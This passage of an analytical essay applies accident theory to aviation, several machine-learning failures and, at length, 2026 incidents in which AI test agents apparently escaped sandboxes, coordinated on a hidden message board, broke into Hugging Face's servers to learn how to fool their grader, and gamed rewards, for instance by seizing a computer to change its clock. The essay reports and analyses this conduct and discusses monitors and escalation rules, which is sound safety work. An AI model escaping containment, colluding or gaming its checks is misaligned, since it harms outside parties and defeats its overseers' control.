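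The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in 1976 to spread such warnings. NASA runs it because pilots would be reluctant to report their mistakes to the FAA, which can suspend their licences. NASA removes names from the reports, and the FAA normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. The waiver does not cover crimes or accidents. Houston, McClure and Crowe quote one report from the co-pilot of an airliner that passed within about 100 feet of a navy jet near San Diego. They also found that reports were increasing faster than the staff who handled them.

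Somebody still has to decide which reports matter. Downer (2017), reviewing Carl Macrae's book *Close Calls* for the LSE, praises its account of the rules of thumb that airline investigators use to pick out the serious ones.

Warren Randolph, a senior NTSB official, told an industry meeting in November 2026 that airlines and regulators had begun sharing data after a series of crashes in the 1990s. He said the sharing worked only because companies trusted that the information would not lead to enforcement action (Aviation International News, *NTSB Stresses Importance of Collaboration and Data Use To Boost Safety*, 2026).

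### What made flying safer?

Very little evidence separates the effect of these institutions from that of other changes. Barnett credits technology, training and the work of the FAA and NTSB, but his paper with Reig Torra does not try to measure how much each contributed. The timing of the improvement does not help much to isolate the institutions' effect. At American Airlines, accidents fell from 24.8 per million departures in 1957–1960 to 9.1 in 1971–1975, according to a table in Haunschild and Sullivan. This drop came before confidential reporting began, while jets were replacing propeller aircraft.

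The closest thing to a test is a target the FAA set in the late 1990s, to cut the death rate on American airlines by 80 per cent by 2007. Slides by Barnett (2019) show that the risk per flight fell from 1 in 2.9 million in 1994–1996 to 1 in 56 million in 2007–2015, a drop of 95 per cent. This is impressive because the FAA chose the target before it knew the result. But the starting years included several terrible crashes, so some improvement was likely anyway. The later figure depends almost entirely on one crash, near Buffalo in 2009, and starting the count a year earlier would have added another crash of about the same size.

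Comparisons between countries show that equipment cannot fully explain airline safety. According to MIT News, passengers in the most dangerous group of countries were 36.5 times as likely to die per boarding in 2018–2022 as those in the safest group, although airlines everywhere buy most of their jets from the same two manufacturers. The difference must come largely from how people fly, maintain and regulate the jets, and from airports and air traffic control. Differences in independent accident investigation may explain part of the gap, but the most dangerous countries also tend to have less money for other safety measures.

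Private flying in the United States suggests that accident investigations and reporting systems are not enough by themselves. The NTSB investigates private crashes too, and private pilots can use the same reporting system, yet their flights are far more dangerous than airline flights. Randolph said the fatal accident rate in private flying had improved but was "flattening out a bit". Airlines also have two professional pilots in each cockpit, regular simulator training and the money to act on what they learn.

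Learning from accidents and improving technology are partly the same process, because engineers often learned from investigations what to build. After the TWA crash, the FAA required airliners to carry a device that warns pilots when they are about to fly into the ground. Congress made collision-avoidance equipment compulsory after an airliner and a small plane collided over Los Angeles in 1986. Researchers could isolate the effect of independent investigation by comparing countries that flew similar aircraft but set up independent investigation boards at different times. Nobody seems to have done this convincingly.

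### When learning works

Airlines learn from accidents under unusually good conditions. They fly thousands of nearly identical aircraft, so a fault found in one can be corrected in all the others. Crashes are impossible to hide, and the wreckage and recorders usually reveal the causes. Designs change slowly enough for old lessons to apply to new aircraft, which is how Downer explains their safety. The world can also survive a plane crash, terrible as it is, and continue flying.

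Few other industries have all these advantages. A transplant patient can die for many reasons, so a surgeon may not be able to tell a mistake from bad luck. A rocket's failure is obvious, but there are few rockets of each type. Nuclear power has too few similar reactors, and its worst errors do too much harm. Good intentions do not make up for these disadvantages. Engineering X's *Learning from failures in complex systems* observes that officials regularly promise that a disaster will never happen again, but the learning often "remains unrealised".

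The Flight Safety Foundation (2022) points out that the fewer accidents airlines have, the less they can learn from them. It wants airlines to study ordinary flights as well, much as Hollnagel proposed.

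## Accidents involving machine learning and big data

When an aircraft part fails, investigators can compare what it did with what its designers specified. This is harder with machine learning, because nobody designs a model's behaviour directly. Engineers collect examples, such as photographs labelled "pedestrian" or "bicycle", and a training program adjusts the numbers inside the model until its answers match most of the labels. The model can then label new photographs. Nobody could list the correct answer for every possible photograph, so engineers test the model on examples they kept out of training and report the share it gets right.

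A model's test accuracy applies only to data like the test examples. Suppose a model labels 99 per cent of its test photographs correctly. Night scenes make up only 1 per cent of the test set, and the model labels 60 per cent of those correctly. If a customer takes half of its photographs at night, accuracy falls to about 80 per cent, although the model is the same. Engineers call this change in the data "data shift". Repairs are also less predictable than in ordinary engineering. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) points out that a model trained further on new data may stop giving the same predictions for old data, so correcting one fault can create another.

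Self-adjusting machines caused problems long before modern AI. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) describes a fault called bursting in the self-adjusting controllers of the 1970s and 1980s. A controller would work well for a long time, suddenly start to oscillate, and then recover. While the plant ran smoothly, the controller's readings varied too little for it to estimate its settings properly, so the settings drifted.

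Three of the best-documented cases date from 2008 to 2019. They involved much simpler models than those in use in 2026, but researchers and investigators know a good deal about what went wrong.

### Google Flu Trends

In 2008 Google began using searches to estimate how many Americans were seeing a doctor with flu-like illness. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention took a week or two to publish the official figures, while Google's estimates were available almost at once. Google's engineers had compared 50 million search terms with 1,152 data points from the official record and kept the 45 terms that fitted best. *Continuous Artificial Prediction Markets as a Syndromic Surveillance Technique* (2020) notes that Google's early paper put the estimates' accuracy at 97 per cent.

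Fitting so many terms to so few data points was risky. If one unrelated term in a million tracks the flu by chance, 50 million terms will include about 50 such terms, enough to fill the whole list. The engineers had to remove terms about high school basketball, which is played during flu season. Even then, the model was partly detecting winter rather than flu. When swine flu arrived out of season in spring 2009, Flu Trends missed the first wave, and Google recalibrated the model.

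The new version of Google Flu Trends gave estimates that were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. In the winter of 2012–13, its estimates reached more than double the official figure and peaked three weeks late, according to *Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation*. A simple projection from three-week-old official figures would have been more accurate. Google stopped publishing the estimates in August 2015.

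Google blamed the errors on heavy news coverage of the flu, which led more people to search for it. That may explain part of one winter's errors, but not two years of them, and the model had handled earlier flu scares. The search engine had also changed. Google reported 86 changes in June and July 2012. It began suggesting related searches in 2011, and in 2012 it began showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms. Both features probably produced extra searches that the model counted as signs of flu. *Some models are useful, but for how long?* (2024), a reanalysis, also concludes that declining accuracy over time played a major role in the errors of 2011–12.

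Downer's account of gaps in engineering knowledge fits Flu Trends' failure in 2009 fairly well. Google's engineers assumed that people would keep searching as they had in a few earlier winters, much as Boeing's engineers assumed that metal in salt air would behave like metal in a dry building. Downer's account fits the later errors badly, because they were visible in the official figures within weeks. In Leveson's terms, the feedback existed but nobody used it to correct the model. Combining Flu Trends with the delayed official figures would have cut the average error by about half.

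Thylstrup, in *Error*, attributes the failure of Flu Trends partly to algorithms that kept learning from faulty assumptions. It seems more likely that the model learned too little, since it hardly changed between 2009 and 2013 while the searches did. Thylstrup is more convincing in arguing that technology companies can later present a failed experiment as a stage of progress. Flu Trends may not qualify as an accident, because nobody seems to have shown that its errors hurt anyone, and doctors and officials still had the official count.

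### Spending as a stand-in for illness

Many American health systems offer extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex needs, and use commercial software to choose the patients. By industry estimates, such tools assess about 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one of these tools in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), using the records of 43,539 White and 6,079 Black patients at a large academic hospital. The software gave each patient a risk score. Patients above the 97th percentile qualified automatically for the extra care, and the hospital asked doctors to consider enrolling those above the 55th.

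If R is the score and Y is a later outcome, such as a patient's health or cost of care, the score treats the two groups alike when:

E[Y | R, White] = E[Y | R, Black]

Patients with the same score should have the same average outcome, whichever group they belong to. But among patients with the same score, average health differed by race. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8.

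The developers had trained the model to predict the cost of care, and Black patients had less access to care. In the hospital's records, average spending was about $6,300 per active chronic condition for White patients ($7,540 ÷ 1.2) and about $4,400 for Black patients ($8,442 ÷ 1.9). The comparison is crude, because some conditions are worse than others, but it shows why a model that forecasts spending well can still misjudge how ill patients are. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise Black patients' share of those receiving extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

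More data might not have helped. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* treats the case as an example of label bias, in which a model learns to predict a flawed substitute for what people care about. Suppose patients who live far from a hospital are sicker than average but see doctors less often. If engineers add distance to the model, it will predict these patients' bills more accurately and move them further down the list for help.

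The control explanation fits this case best. As with Mars Polar Lander, the software did what its designers had specified. The hospital's process model was wrong because it treated a forecast of spending as a measure of need. Kroll and colleagues add that the developers were explicitly concerned about bias but did not see that using cost as the measure was hiding it.

But a control analysis requires someone to decide first which losses matter. If the hospital had listed only overspending as a loss, an analyst could have found that the system met every constraint. There was also no crash to investigate, and patients who missed out had no way of knowing. The researchers found the problem because they had unusual access to the data behind a commercial product. They later worked with its developer on a remedy, according to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*.

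### The Uber test car

At 9.58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo that the ride-hailing company Uber had converted to drive itself killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from a crosswalk. The NTSB published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The timeline below draws on summaries of those findings by Bus & Motorcoach News and Smart Cities Dive, and on the article *Blind Spot*.

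| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The car's sensors detected Herzberg |
| 5.6 to 1.5 | The software kept changing its label for her and did not predict her path |
| 1.5 | She was partly in the car's lane, and the software planned to steer around her as if she were standing still |
| 1.2 | The software labelled her a moving bicycle and recognized that a collision was imminent |
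| 0.2 | The car alerted the safety driver that it was slowing down |

Each time the label changed, the software discarded the record of Herzberg's earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing. Its designers had not allowed for people who cross outside crosswalks. They had also disabled emergency braking because it behaved erratically, and had programmed the car to wait one second before responding to an emergency so that it would not react to false alarms.

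At 40 mph, a car needs about 23 metres to stop under hard braking (17.9² ÷ (2 × 7)). The sensors first detected Herzberg when she was about 100 metres away. At 1.2 seconds before impact she was about 21 metres away, and braking hard even then would have removed most of the car's speed.

The safety driver was looking down towards her phone. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of drivers among the contributing factors. According to Fortune (2019), the Uber unit had no standalone safety division or formal safety plan. Less than five months before the crash, it had reduced the number of people in each test car from two to one. Uber told investigators that its revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact, though by then its engineers knew exactly what the software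 had to detect.

Bainbridge's argument about automation fits the driver's lapse, and Reason's latent conditions fit Uber's decisions. The driver also fits the idea of a moral crumple zone, since prosecutors charged her but not the company. Human error, however, does little to explain why the car needed her to intervene.

Machine learning also does not fully explain the crash. Learned models probably caused the unstable labels, but the engineers' design choices made the car discard Herzberg's track and delay braking. A car can avoid an object without identifying it, so the wrong labels would have mattered much less if the engineers had made the car slow down for anything moving towards its path.

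### Do the older concepts carry over?

The way models depend on data is fairly similar to interactive complexity. The people improving Google's search engine unintentionally affected the work of the people counting flu searches. Even within one model, training adjusts many numbers together, so adding one kind of example can change the answers to apparently unrelated questions. Kroll and colleagues warn that treating a large model as a single component merely hides these interactions. But engineers can copy a model, give it the same input again and change one thing at a time, which nobody could do with the reactor at Three Mile Island.

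Acting automatically on a model's output removes slack, as tight coupling does. The hospital software enrolled the top 3 per cent of patients automatically but referred the next 42 per cent to a doctor, who might know something that the score left out. Williams and Yampolskiy recommend asking how long a model's output takes to have an effect, how much an operator can see, and how easily the operator can correct it. The comparison with a nuclear plant fails because physics imposes much of the coupling there, whereas a hospital can choose whether the same model makes the decision or advises a doctor. Slack in the wrong place can also be harmful, as when Uber's one-second pause delayed braking while the car kept moving.

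Organizations that use the same model are exposed to a common-cause failure. Suppose a patient who needs help applies to three hospitals whose models each wrongly reject 5 per cent of such patients. All three will reject the patient about once in 8,000 cases (0.05³) if the models' errors are independent, but once in 20 if the hospitals share a model.

Kroll and colleagues give the example of a faulty data update to ordinary security software, which stopped computers around the world in 2024. They say it affected "a large fraction of the world's computers", but Microsoft estimated about 8.5 million, less than 1 per cent of those running Windows. The disruption was serious because airlines and other essential services owned many of them. One advantage of a shared model is that its developer can correct it everywhere at once, as manufacturers do with a type of airliner. Using different models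 also helps less if developers trained them on the same data.

Success on benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, can reassure people just as a run of successful shuttle flights can. If a model makes no harmful errors in 10,000 independent tests, its true rate of such errors could still be nearly 3 in 10,000, by the rule for failure-free tests. At that rate, the model would make nearly 3,000 harmful errors in ten million decisions.

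The shuttle's record came from real use, which benchmarks usually don't involve, so in that respect benchmarks are weaker evidence. But engineers can easily run millions of tests and search specifically for failures. Williams and Yampolskiy describe research in which deliberately difficult conditions exposed failures that random testing would almost never have found. Normalization of deviance fits poorly here, because a high benchmark score is not an anomaly.

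The opacity of machine learning models widens the gaps in engineers' knowledge. Boeing's engineers had a theory of how cracks grow, but no comparable theory explains which details an image model relies on. Changing a single pixel can sometimes make such a model mislabel an image. Software that explains a model's answers may help, though Williams and Yampolskiy warn that a misleading explanation can be worse than none, as conflicting gauges were at Three Mile Island.

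Downer's idea of an epistemic accident applies only if the engineers had good reasons for their false belief. Data shift is a well-known problem, so a developer who ignores it can hardly claim to have had good reasons. Some of the opacity is also deliberate. Google never published the 45 search terms used in Flu Trends, and most hospital software is proprietary.

### The dispute over "accident"

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, defined accidents in machine learning as "unintended and harmful behavior that may emerge from poor design". The definition covers the Uber software and probably the hospital software, since its designers chose the wrong thing to predict. It fits less well when the main weakness is outside the design, as when Uber removed the second person from its test cars.

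Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe argued in 2019 that dividing AI risks into accidents and misuse leaves out a third category, which they called structural risk. AI can change people's incentives in ways that lead to harm even if nobody intends it and no system malfunctions. For example, if AI made it easier to find submarines carrying nuclear missiles, a government might fear losing its ability to retaliate and put its forces on a more dangerous footing.

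Williams and Yampolskiy found some malicious intent in eight of 92 incidents from a public database, and infer that most AI incidents are accidents. But this two-way division between malice and accident can group very different events together, since their "accidents" include everything that happened without malice, from a sudden crash to years of biased decisions. Darius and colleagues make a more useful distinction between sudden catastrophes, such as a blackout caused by a mistake in an automated power grid, and slow damage, such as the political polarization they attribute partly to social media algorithms.

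The hospital software did unintended harm, but no particular event caused it. An English court similarly refused to compensate a man who had breathed sewer gas for six hours, because the harm had no definite moment. The word "accident" can also suggest that nobody is responsible, although somebody chose to have the software predict cost because the data were convenient. Thylstrup asks who has the power to call something an error and who has to live with the consequences. In this case the developer and the hospitals had that power, and the patients did not know there was anything to dispute.

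Avoiding the word "accident" has a disadvantage, however. The NTSB investigated Herzberg's death because it was a road accident, while nobody had a similar duty to investigate the hospital software. A reasonable compromise is to let the use of the word depend on what people knew. Before Obermeyer and colleagues published their results in October 2019, the harm resembled an accident because it was unintended and apparently unnoticed. A hospital that understood the findings and kept using the uncorrected score was accepting the harm, like the managers who leave a leaking pipe for another year.

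### Proposals

In *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, Dietterich (2018) argues that people and AI systems together must form a high reliability organization wherever errors could be catastrophic. He recommends combining several different models so that one model's mistake is less likely to decide the outcome. He also recommends against using AI in settings where the people around it cannot be reliable.

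Dietterich's example is face recognition by the police in South Wales. At 15 public events, the system correctly identified 234 people with outstanding warrants and gave 2,451 false alarms, so about 91 per cent of its alarms were wrong. Officers with time to check each alarm might cope with this. An officer facing someone believed to be armed would not have that time, so Dietterich questions putting the technology in body cameras. He is right to consider who must deal with the errors as well as how many there are.

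He also wants AI to monitor human teams for complacency and hubris and to halt their work when it detects them. That seems less wise, because the monitor would produce false alarms, and stopping a surgical team mid-operation could kill the patient.

Other writers start from Perrow. Matthijs Maas argued in 2018 that even narrow AI systems are prone to normal accidents, because they are often opaque, connected to one another and used under competitive pressure. He wanted lawmakers and the organizations using AI to prepare for failures that spread before anyone notices. In 2023 Federico Bianchi, Amanda Cercas Curry and Dirk Hovy predicted that algorithms would interact more directly as they became more common, and that a normal accident would eventually happen. Like Perrow's own forecasts, their prediction includes no rate or date, so it is hard to see what could disprove it.

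Williams and Yampolskiy try to make the theory usable before an accident. They score coupling and complexity from 1 to 5, and also consider how well people understand the technology and how much damage it could do. They score each use of a model separately, which improves on Perrow's placing of whole industries on a grid. But they admit that judging complexity is subjective. To find out whether the scores predict accidents, someone would have to check them against both systems that later fail and systems that do not.

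### Organizations before models

Kroll and colleagues (July 2026) make the fullest argument for applying the study of accidents to AI. They think AI companies are neglecting six lessons: organizations underestimate risks, reward growth over safety, rush, suppress bad news, assume that safe parts make a safe system, and leave operators or users to take the blame.

An internal test at Silicon Valley Bank showed that rising interest rates could seriously damage the bank, and its risk staff responded by changing the assumptions in their model. The bank collapsed about two and a half years later. An AI company could do something similar by replacing a safety test that its product keeps failing.

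Safety scholars are sceptical of documents and benchmarks that have no effect on decisions. A test doesn't protect anyone if managers can release a product that fails it. Appointing an official critic may not help either, because experiments have found that an assigned devil's advocate has little effect when colleagues regard the dissent as a formality. A critic needs access to information, protection from retaliation and some influence over the decision.

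Their positive example is site reliability engineering, the discipline that keeps large internet services running. A company decides in advance how much failure it will tolerate. If it promises that a service will work 99.9 per cent of the time, it allows about 43 minutes of failure in a 30-day month. Once failures exceed this limit, engineers can delay new features, and executives can overrule them, but not without consequences. Kroll and colleagues think this works mainly because reliability engineers got executives to commit in advance to a long-term reputation for reliability, even when that delays new products. They suggest that regulation or outside pressure might push companies with less interest in such a commitment to make one.

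Some of their claims are too strong. They say the Chernobyl investigation found no departures from procedure by the operators, but the revised report of 1992 still faulted the operators for changing the test conditions on the spot. They also say that a system that causes harm is unsafe at any level of performance. That standard would make every airliner unsafe, and it does not help a hospital choose between an imperfect model and overworked staff who may miss more patients.

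Their most contentious argument is about existential risk, the possibility that advanced AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future. They "reject questions of risk 'from AI,' as a disaster in itself", and object to focusing on hypothetical inventions. They argue that people who worry about such disasters have settled on a narrow set of technical remedies and draw attention away from the organizations whose systems are hurting people now.

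The argument is a good reason to study companies and regulators as well as models, but it does not rule out a future system causing a catastrophe. Safety engineers routinely analyse accidents that have never happened, and Kroll and colleagues recommend imagining disasters before a system goes into use. Like many people worried about existential risk, they also count the "AI race" as a hazard. The two sides disagree about which harms deserve attention first, but they could support many of the same controls on a company that is moving too fast.

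### Hazard analysis of learned models

Kroll and colleagues favour Leveson's methods but ask whether these work for systems that nobody has fully specified. In *From Silos to Systems* (2024), Shalaleh Rismani and colleagues tried STPA on three cases, involving linear regression (a simple statistical model), a system that learns by trial and error, and a generative AI model. They concluded that the main steps could be used with some adaptation.

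This is plausible, since STPA never required an analyst to predict everything a controller might do. An analyst could identify "the car does not brake for an object in its path" as an unsafe action without knowing how the software assigns labels. Deciding which harms to include is harder when people disagree about fairness. Kroll and colleagues also fear that a company might treat a completed analysis as proof of safety.

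The three cases show that researchers can use STPA on learned models, but not that it finds more dangers than other methods or prevents harm. The evidence from aviation is better because analysts there found flaws that matched engine shutdowns they had not known about. Researchers could run a similar test by giving teams the design documents for Uber's car or the hospital software, with the outcome removed. The teams could not include anyone who had heard of either case.

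## The AI agent incidents of 2026

People decided what to do with most of the estimates from Google Flu Trends and the scores from the hospital software. An AI agent, by contrast, is a program in which a language model takes actions itself, such as searching the web or running commands on a computer, until it finishes a task or reaches a limit. In July 2026, about 700 agents that OpenAI was testing took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody at OpenAI had asked for the attack or knew about it at the time. Schneier and Raghavan write in *Measuring the Tendency of AI Agents to Go Rogue* (2026) that the attack looked like the work of a sophisticated criminal group.

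The attack on Hugging Face is by far the best documented incident, but there have been many smaller ones. METR, a non-profit that tests AI agents, has recorded 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, broke out of a test environment or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Anthropic and Meta have also said that their models hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

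### From May to August

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. To pass a task, an agent has to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated computer without internet access. Most of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release and had trained to be persistent and to collaborate. The others ran on a version of GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents escaped by exploiting previously unknown flaws in a software service that the sandboxes shared.

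| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training leaves a note in the shared service, asking other agents for a missing file |
| Late May | Agents use the service to reach the internet, and an internal team notices both the messages and the internet access |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert; on-call staff trace it to the agents and advise that the evaluation can continue |
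| 4–6 July | The service fails under the agents' traffic; security staff find that agents had taken control of it, and rebuild it |
| 7 July | OpenAI restarts the evaluations |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and set up a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the breach without knowing who was responsible |
| 19–20 July | A second alert leads OpenAI to connect its agents with the breach |
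| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |
| 26 August | OpenAI and a team of outside researchers publish separate reports |

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories. They also broke into OpenAI's research systems, though OpenAI says its customers' data was not affected. On 25 July OpenAI stopped all work with the research model. It also paused some training of models intended for release, and on 26 August it was still holding back its largest planned training run.

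Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined what the agents were trying to do. All three worked for METR, a non-profit, with Greenblatt on contract from Redwood Research, another non-profit. Within hours of setting up the July message board, the agents had found a way to generate the flag for any task. But some had read the paper describing ExploitGym and expected the automatic scorer to check how they had obtained the flag. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make that check, so the attack could not have improved their results.

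Many of the agents probably had impossible tasks. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, yet those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one ((0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700)).

### A normal accident?

*OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026), by a historian of hacking, draws on Perrow to argue that we should expect such incidents as our technology gets more complicated, and even welcome them. The essay uses the Morris worm as a precedent. In November 1988 Robert Morris, a Cornell graduate student, released a program meant to measure the size of the early internet. Because of a bug, it overwhelmed some 6,000 computers, about a tenth of the network. A few administrators who happened to know one another's phone numbers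 stopped it. Five weeks later, a Computer Emergency Response Team was announced, which began with four part-time workers. A reasonably complete international network of such teams was not in place until about 2005.

The interactions between the agents were unplanned. OpenAI blames an unexpected combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. But the system was not tightly coupled in the two weeks between the alert of 27 June and the break-in, since staff could have stopped the evaluation on any of those days. OpenAI's on-call staff had also largely worked out what was happening, which the operators at Three Mile Island could not do. Part of the combination was foreseeable too, because ExploitGym's creators had said that some of its tasks might be impossible.

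The historian's advice to build emergency teams before the next incident is sensible whether or not the accident was "normal". The argument for welcoming accidents is less convincing. Perrow thought that if accidents were inevitable, society might have to redesign or abandon the technology. The historian replies that society can also decide that accidents are preferable to redesign. But in this case another company took the risk, and Hugging Face, whose servers the agents broke into, had no say in the decision.

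### Warnings that went nowhere

The evidence for Turner's account of missed warnings is much better. The team that noticed the message board in late May had seen the essential facts more than six weeks before the attack. The staff who handled the alert of 27 June saw them too. Yet OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for responding to incidents were unaware of the message board or of how much the communication between agents mattered. They had the known flaw repaired and the evaluations restarted, and agents were back on the internet by the early hours of the next day. This is what Vaughan called structural secrecy. The information did not reach the people who decided whether to restart, although OpenAI does not describe anyone hiding it.

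Hindsight makes the June decision look worse than it may have been. Models in the evaluation had to attack software, so an alert about suspicious activity could have looked like a sign the test was working. OpenAI does not say how many other alerts the on-call staff were handling, which would help in judging their decision. The restart on 7 July is harder to defend, because by then staff knew that agents had taken over a system outside the test.

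OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) admits that weak escalation contributed to the incident and describes a new rule that requires staff to pause the activity after the most serious alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, whereas on the night before the *Challenger* launch, the people who wanted to wait had to prove the danger. The rule will probably last only if false alarms are rare. If a monitor wrongly flags one run in 1,000 and the company does 10,000 runs a day, staff will get ten false alarms a day, and somebody will soon suggest making the monitor less sensitive.

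### Safeguards with a common weakness

Several barriers were meant to contain the agents. The agents had no direct access to the internet and no permitted way to communicate with one another, and security software monitored the network. But many sandboxes shared a service and a login, so flaws in that service let agents past both of the first two barriers. Axios reports that when agents broke into OpenAI's own systems, the secrets they could read included credentials for the security software.

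A management decision removed several other safeguards together, much as cost cutting had disabled three protections at Bhopal. When customers use OpenAI's agents, the model has standing instructions to stay within bounds, and a second model can review risky actions. For some internal work, OpenAI also used software to search agents' written reasoning for signs of trouble. None of these protections covered the ExploitGym runs. OpenAI says its current reasoning monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach.

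OpenAI also found that the instructions and software around its customer products could make agents more than 100 times less likely to attack other systems during ExploitGym. That is encouraging, but OpenAI ran these tests itself, after the event, and its technical report describes similar results as preliminary. Even a hundredfold improvement might not have been enough. If it had reduced the number of attackers from 700 to an average of seven, and the agents had acted independently, the chance of having no attackers would still have been only about 1 in 1,100 (e^−7), and a single agent could post stolen credentials for others to use.

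### Knowledge and control

OpenAI had tested the sandbox, and the flaws that the agents used in July were previously unknown, so its engineers may have had good reasons in the spring to believe that the sandbox would hold. On 7 July they no longer had such reasons, because agents had already broken out once. Only the first escape could therefore count as an epistemic accident in Downer's sense.

The engineers also assumed that agents in separate sandboxes would work separately. OpenAI searched its training records only after the attack, and found that agents had occasionally improvised ways to share information. As in the Aloha accident, evidence against the engineers' assumption existed beforehand.

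In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Hochstein (2026) thinks such surprises will continue. He writes that agents may break through a company's security to finish a task, which would seem unreasonable in a human colleague, and that more capable agents may be even harder to predict. He treats agents as a form of automatic control because companies are starting to use them to repair faults in computer systems. He expects that agents will one day make a fault worse while trying to repair it, and that people will then have to understand the original fault and the failed repairs at the same time. This extends Bainbridge's argument about automation. OpenAI's staff had a mild version of this problem in early July, when they rebuilt the shared service without fully understanding what the agents had been using it for.

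Leveson's theory covers most of this evidence. The safety constraint was that agents under test must not act on systems outside the test. The sandbox did not enforce this constraint. The managers' process model was also wrong, because they thought they were dealing with a flaw in a piece of software when agents were cooperating through it.

The theory also covers training, which the other accounts mostly leave out. In reinforcement learning, a training program rewards a model for completing tasks, and the model becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned the reward. One agent had to publish a post with a particular time on it, but the page had no way to set the time. The agent took full control of the computer, changed the time and received its reward. OpenAI found that this kind of probing increased during one of the training runs that produced the research model. The reward measured whether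 the agent had finished the task, not how, much as the hospital software measured spending instead of illness. "Inadequate control" still describes almost any accident, but here it points to a specific cause that OpenAI can correct.

### Are AI companies drifting?

Barkett and colleagues argue that AI companies are predisposed to drift towards disaster as NASA did, however capable their models become. They identify four mechanisms: pressure to produce, false assurance from past success, structural secrecy, and the weakening of independent oversight. They think that each of their historical cases mainly illustrates one mechanism, but that AI companies show all four at once and have far less experience than NASA or Boeing had.

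The attack on Hugging Face is good evidence of structural secrecy and weaker evidence of the rest. OpenAI's report does not explain why the company restarted the evaluations so quickly, so production pressure is only a guess. Independent oversight can hardly have weakened, because there was so little of it. Barkett and colleagues mention the incident when discussing false assurance, but an escape alone does not show that staff had come to regard escapes as normal. The decision of 27 June comes closest to showing this, but it was a single decision, whereas Vaughan followed O-ring damage through years of reviews.

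They admit that "consistency is not proof". When safety researchers resign or a company rewrites its safety policy, the company may be drifting, or it may be learning under difficult conditions. They propose telling these apart by studying successive versions of the published policies. Changes that follow new safety findings would suggest learning, and looser rules that follow a competitor's move would suggest drift. This is a good proposal because it doesn't require waiting for a disaster and working backwards.

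But competitors make moves all the time. Suppose important rival models come out at random, one every three weeks on average. About 76 per cent of policy changes would then come within 30 days after a release by chance (1 − e^(−30/21)). Researchers would need to find a clearly higher figure, or ask people who don't know the dates to judge whether each change loosened the rules. Barkett and colleagues also want to analyse the public statements of people who have left AI companies. Those statements are useful, but people who resign in protest are much more likely to make them than satisfied employees who stay.

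Their most practical recommendation is that a company should need positive evidence of safety before each stage of a release, and that someone outside the management chain that wants to ship should have the power to halt it. A check before release would have come too late to prevent the attack on Hugging Face, because the research model did its damage during testing and OpenAI never meant to release it. The rule would also have to cover training and evaluation.

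### Components that pursue goals

An agent with a goal may search for a way around whatever stops it, unlike a faulty part such as the valve that stuck open at Three Mile Island. This can make layered safeguards less effective. If four independent barriers each stop nine in ten random hazards, only one hazard in 10,000 gets through all four, because the small probabilities multiply. They no longer multiply if an agent can keep trying and keep the progress it has made. It then needs an average of ten attempts at each barrier, or 40 in total.

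A message board also helps agents, because they can work on different barriers and share the results. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments. To collect information for the group, others volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks.

Copies of one model also tend to respond alike. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 per cent joined in, although they often acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. OpenAI describes an agent that paused to consider whether to run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent continued. Some agents refused to take part, but this did not stop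 the others.

The problem is not entirely new, because security engineers have always planned for intelligent opponents, but the opponent is not usually the component under test. As in sabotage, a purpose explains much of what happened, but here the purpose was the agents' goal, and no person intended harm.

Many alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, therefore think that AI needs its own methods. One of the outside investigators, writing on Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a major warning shot and possibly the last. If barriers will eventually fail against a capable enough agent, it makes sense to change what the agent tries to do. OpenAI plans to reward agents for stopping when a task is impossible and to train them to distrust unauthorized instructions from other agents.

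Safety scholars such as Kroll and colleagues would look first at the organization, and the July attack mostly supports that approach. OpenAI would probably have prevented the attack by stopping the evaluation on 27 June or removing the shared service on 5 July, and neither step required a scientific advance. The reasoning monitor might also have prevented it, but that monitor came from alignment research.

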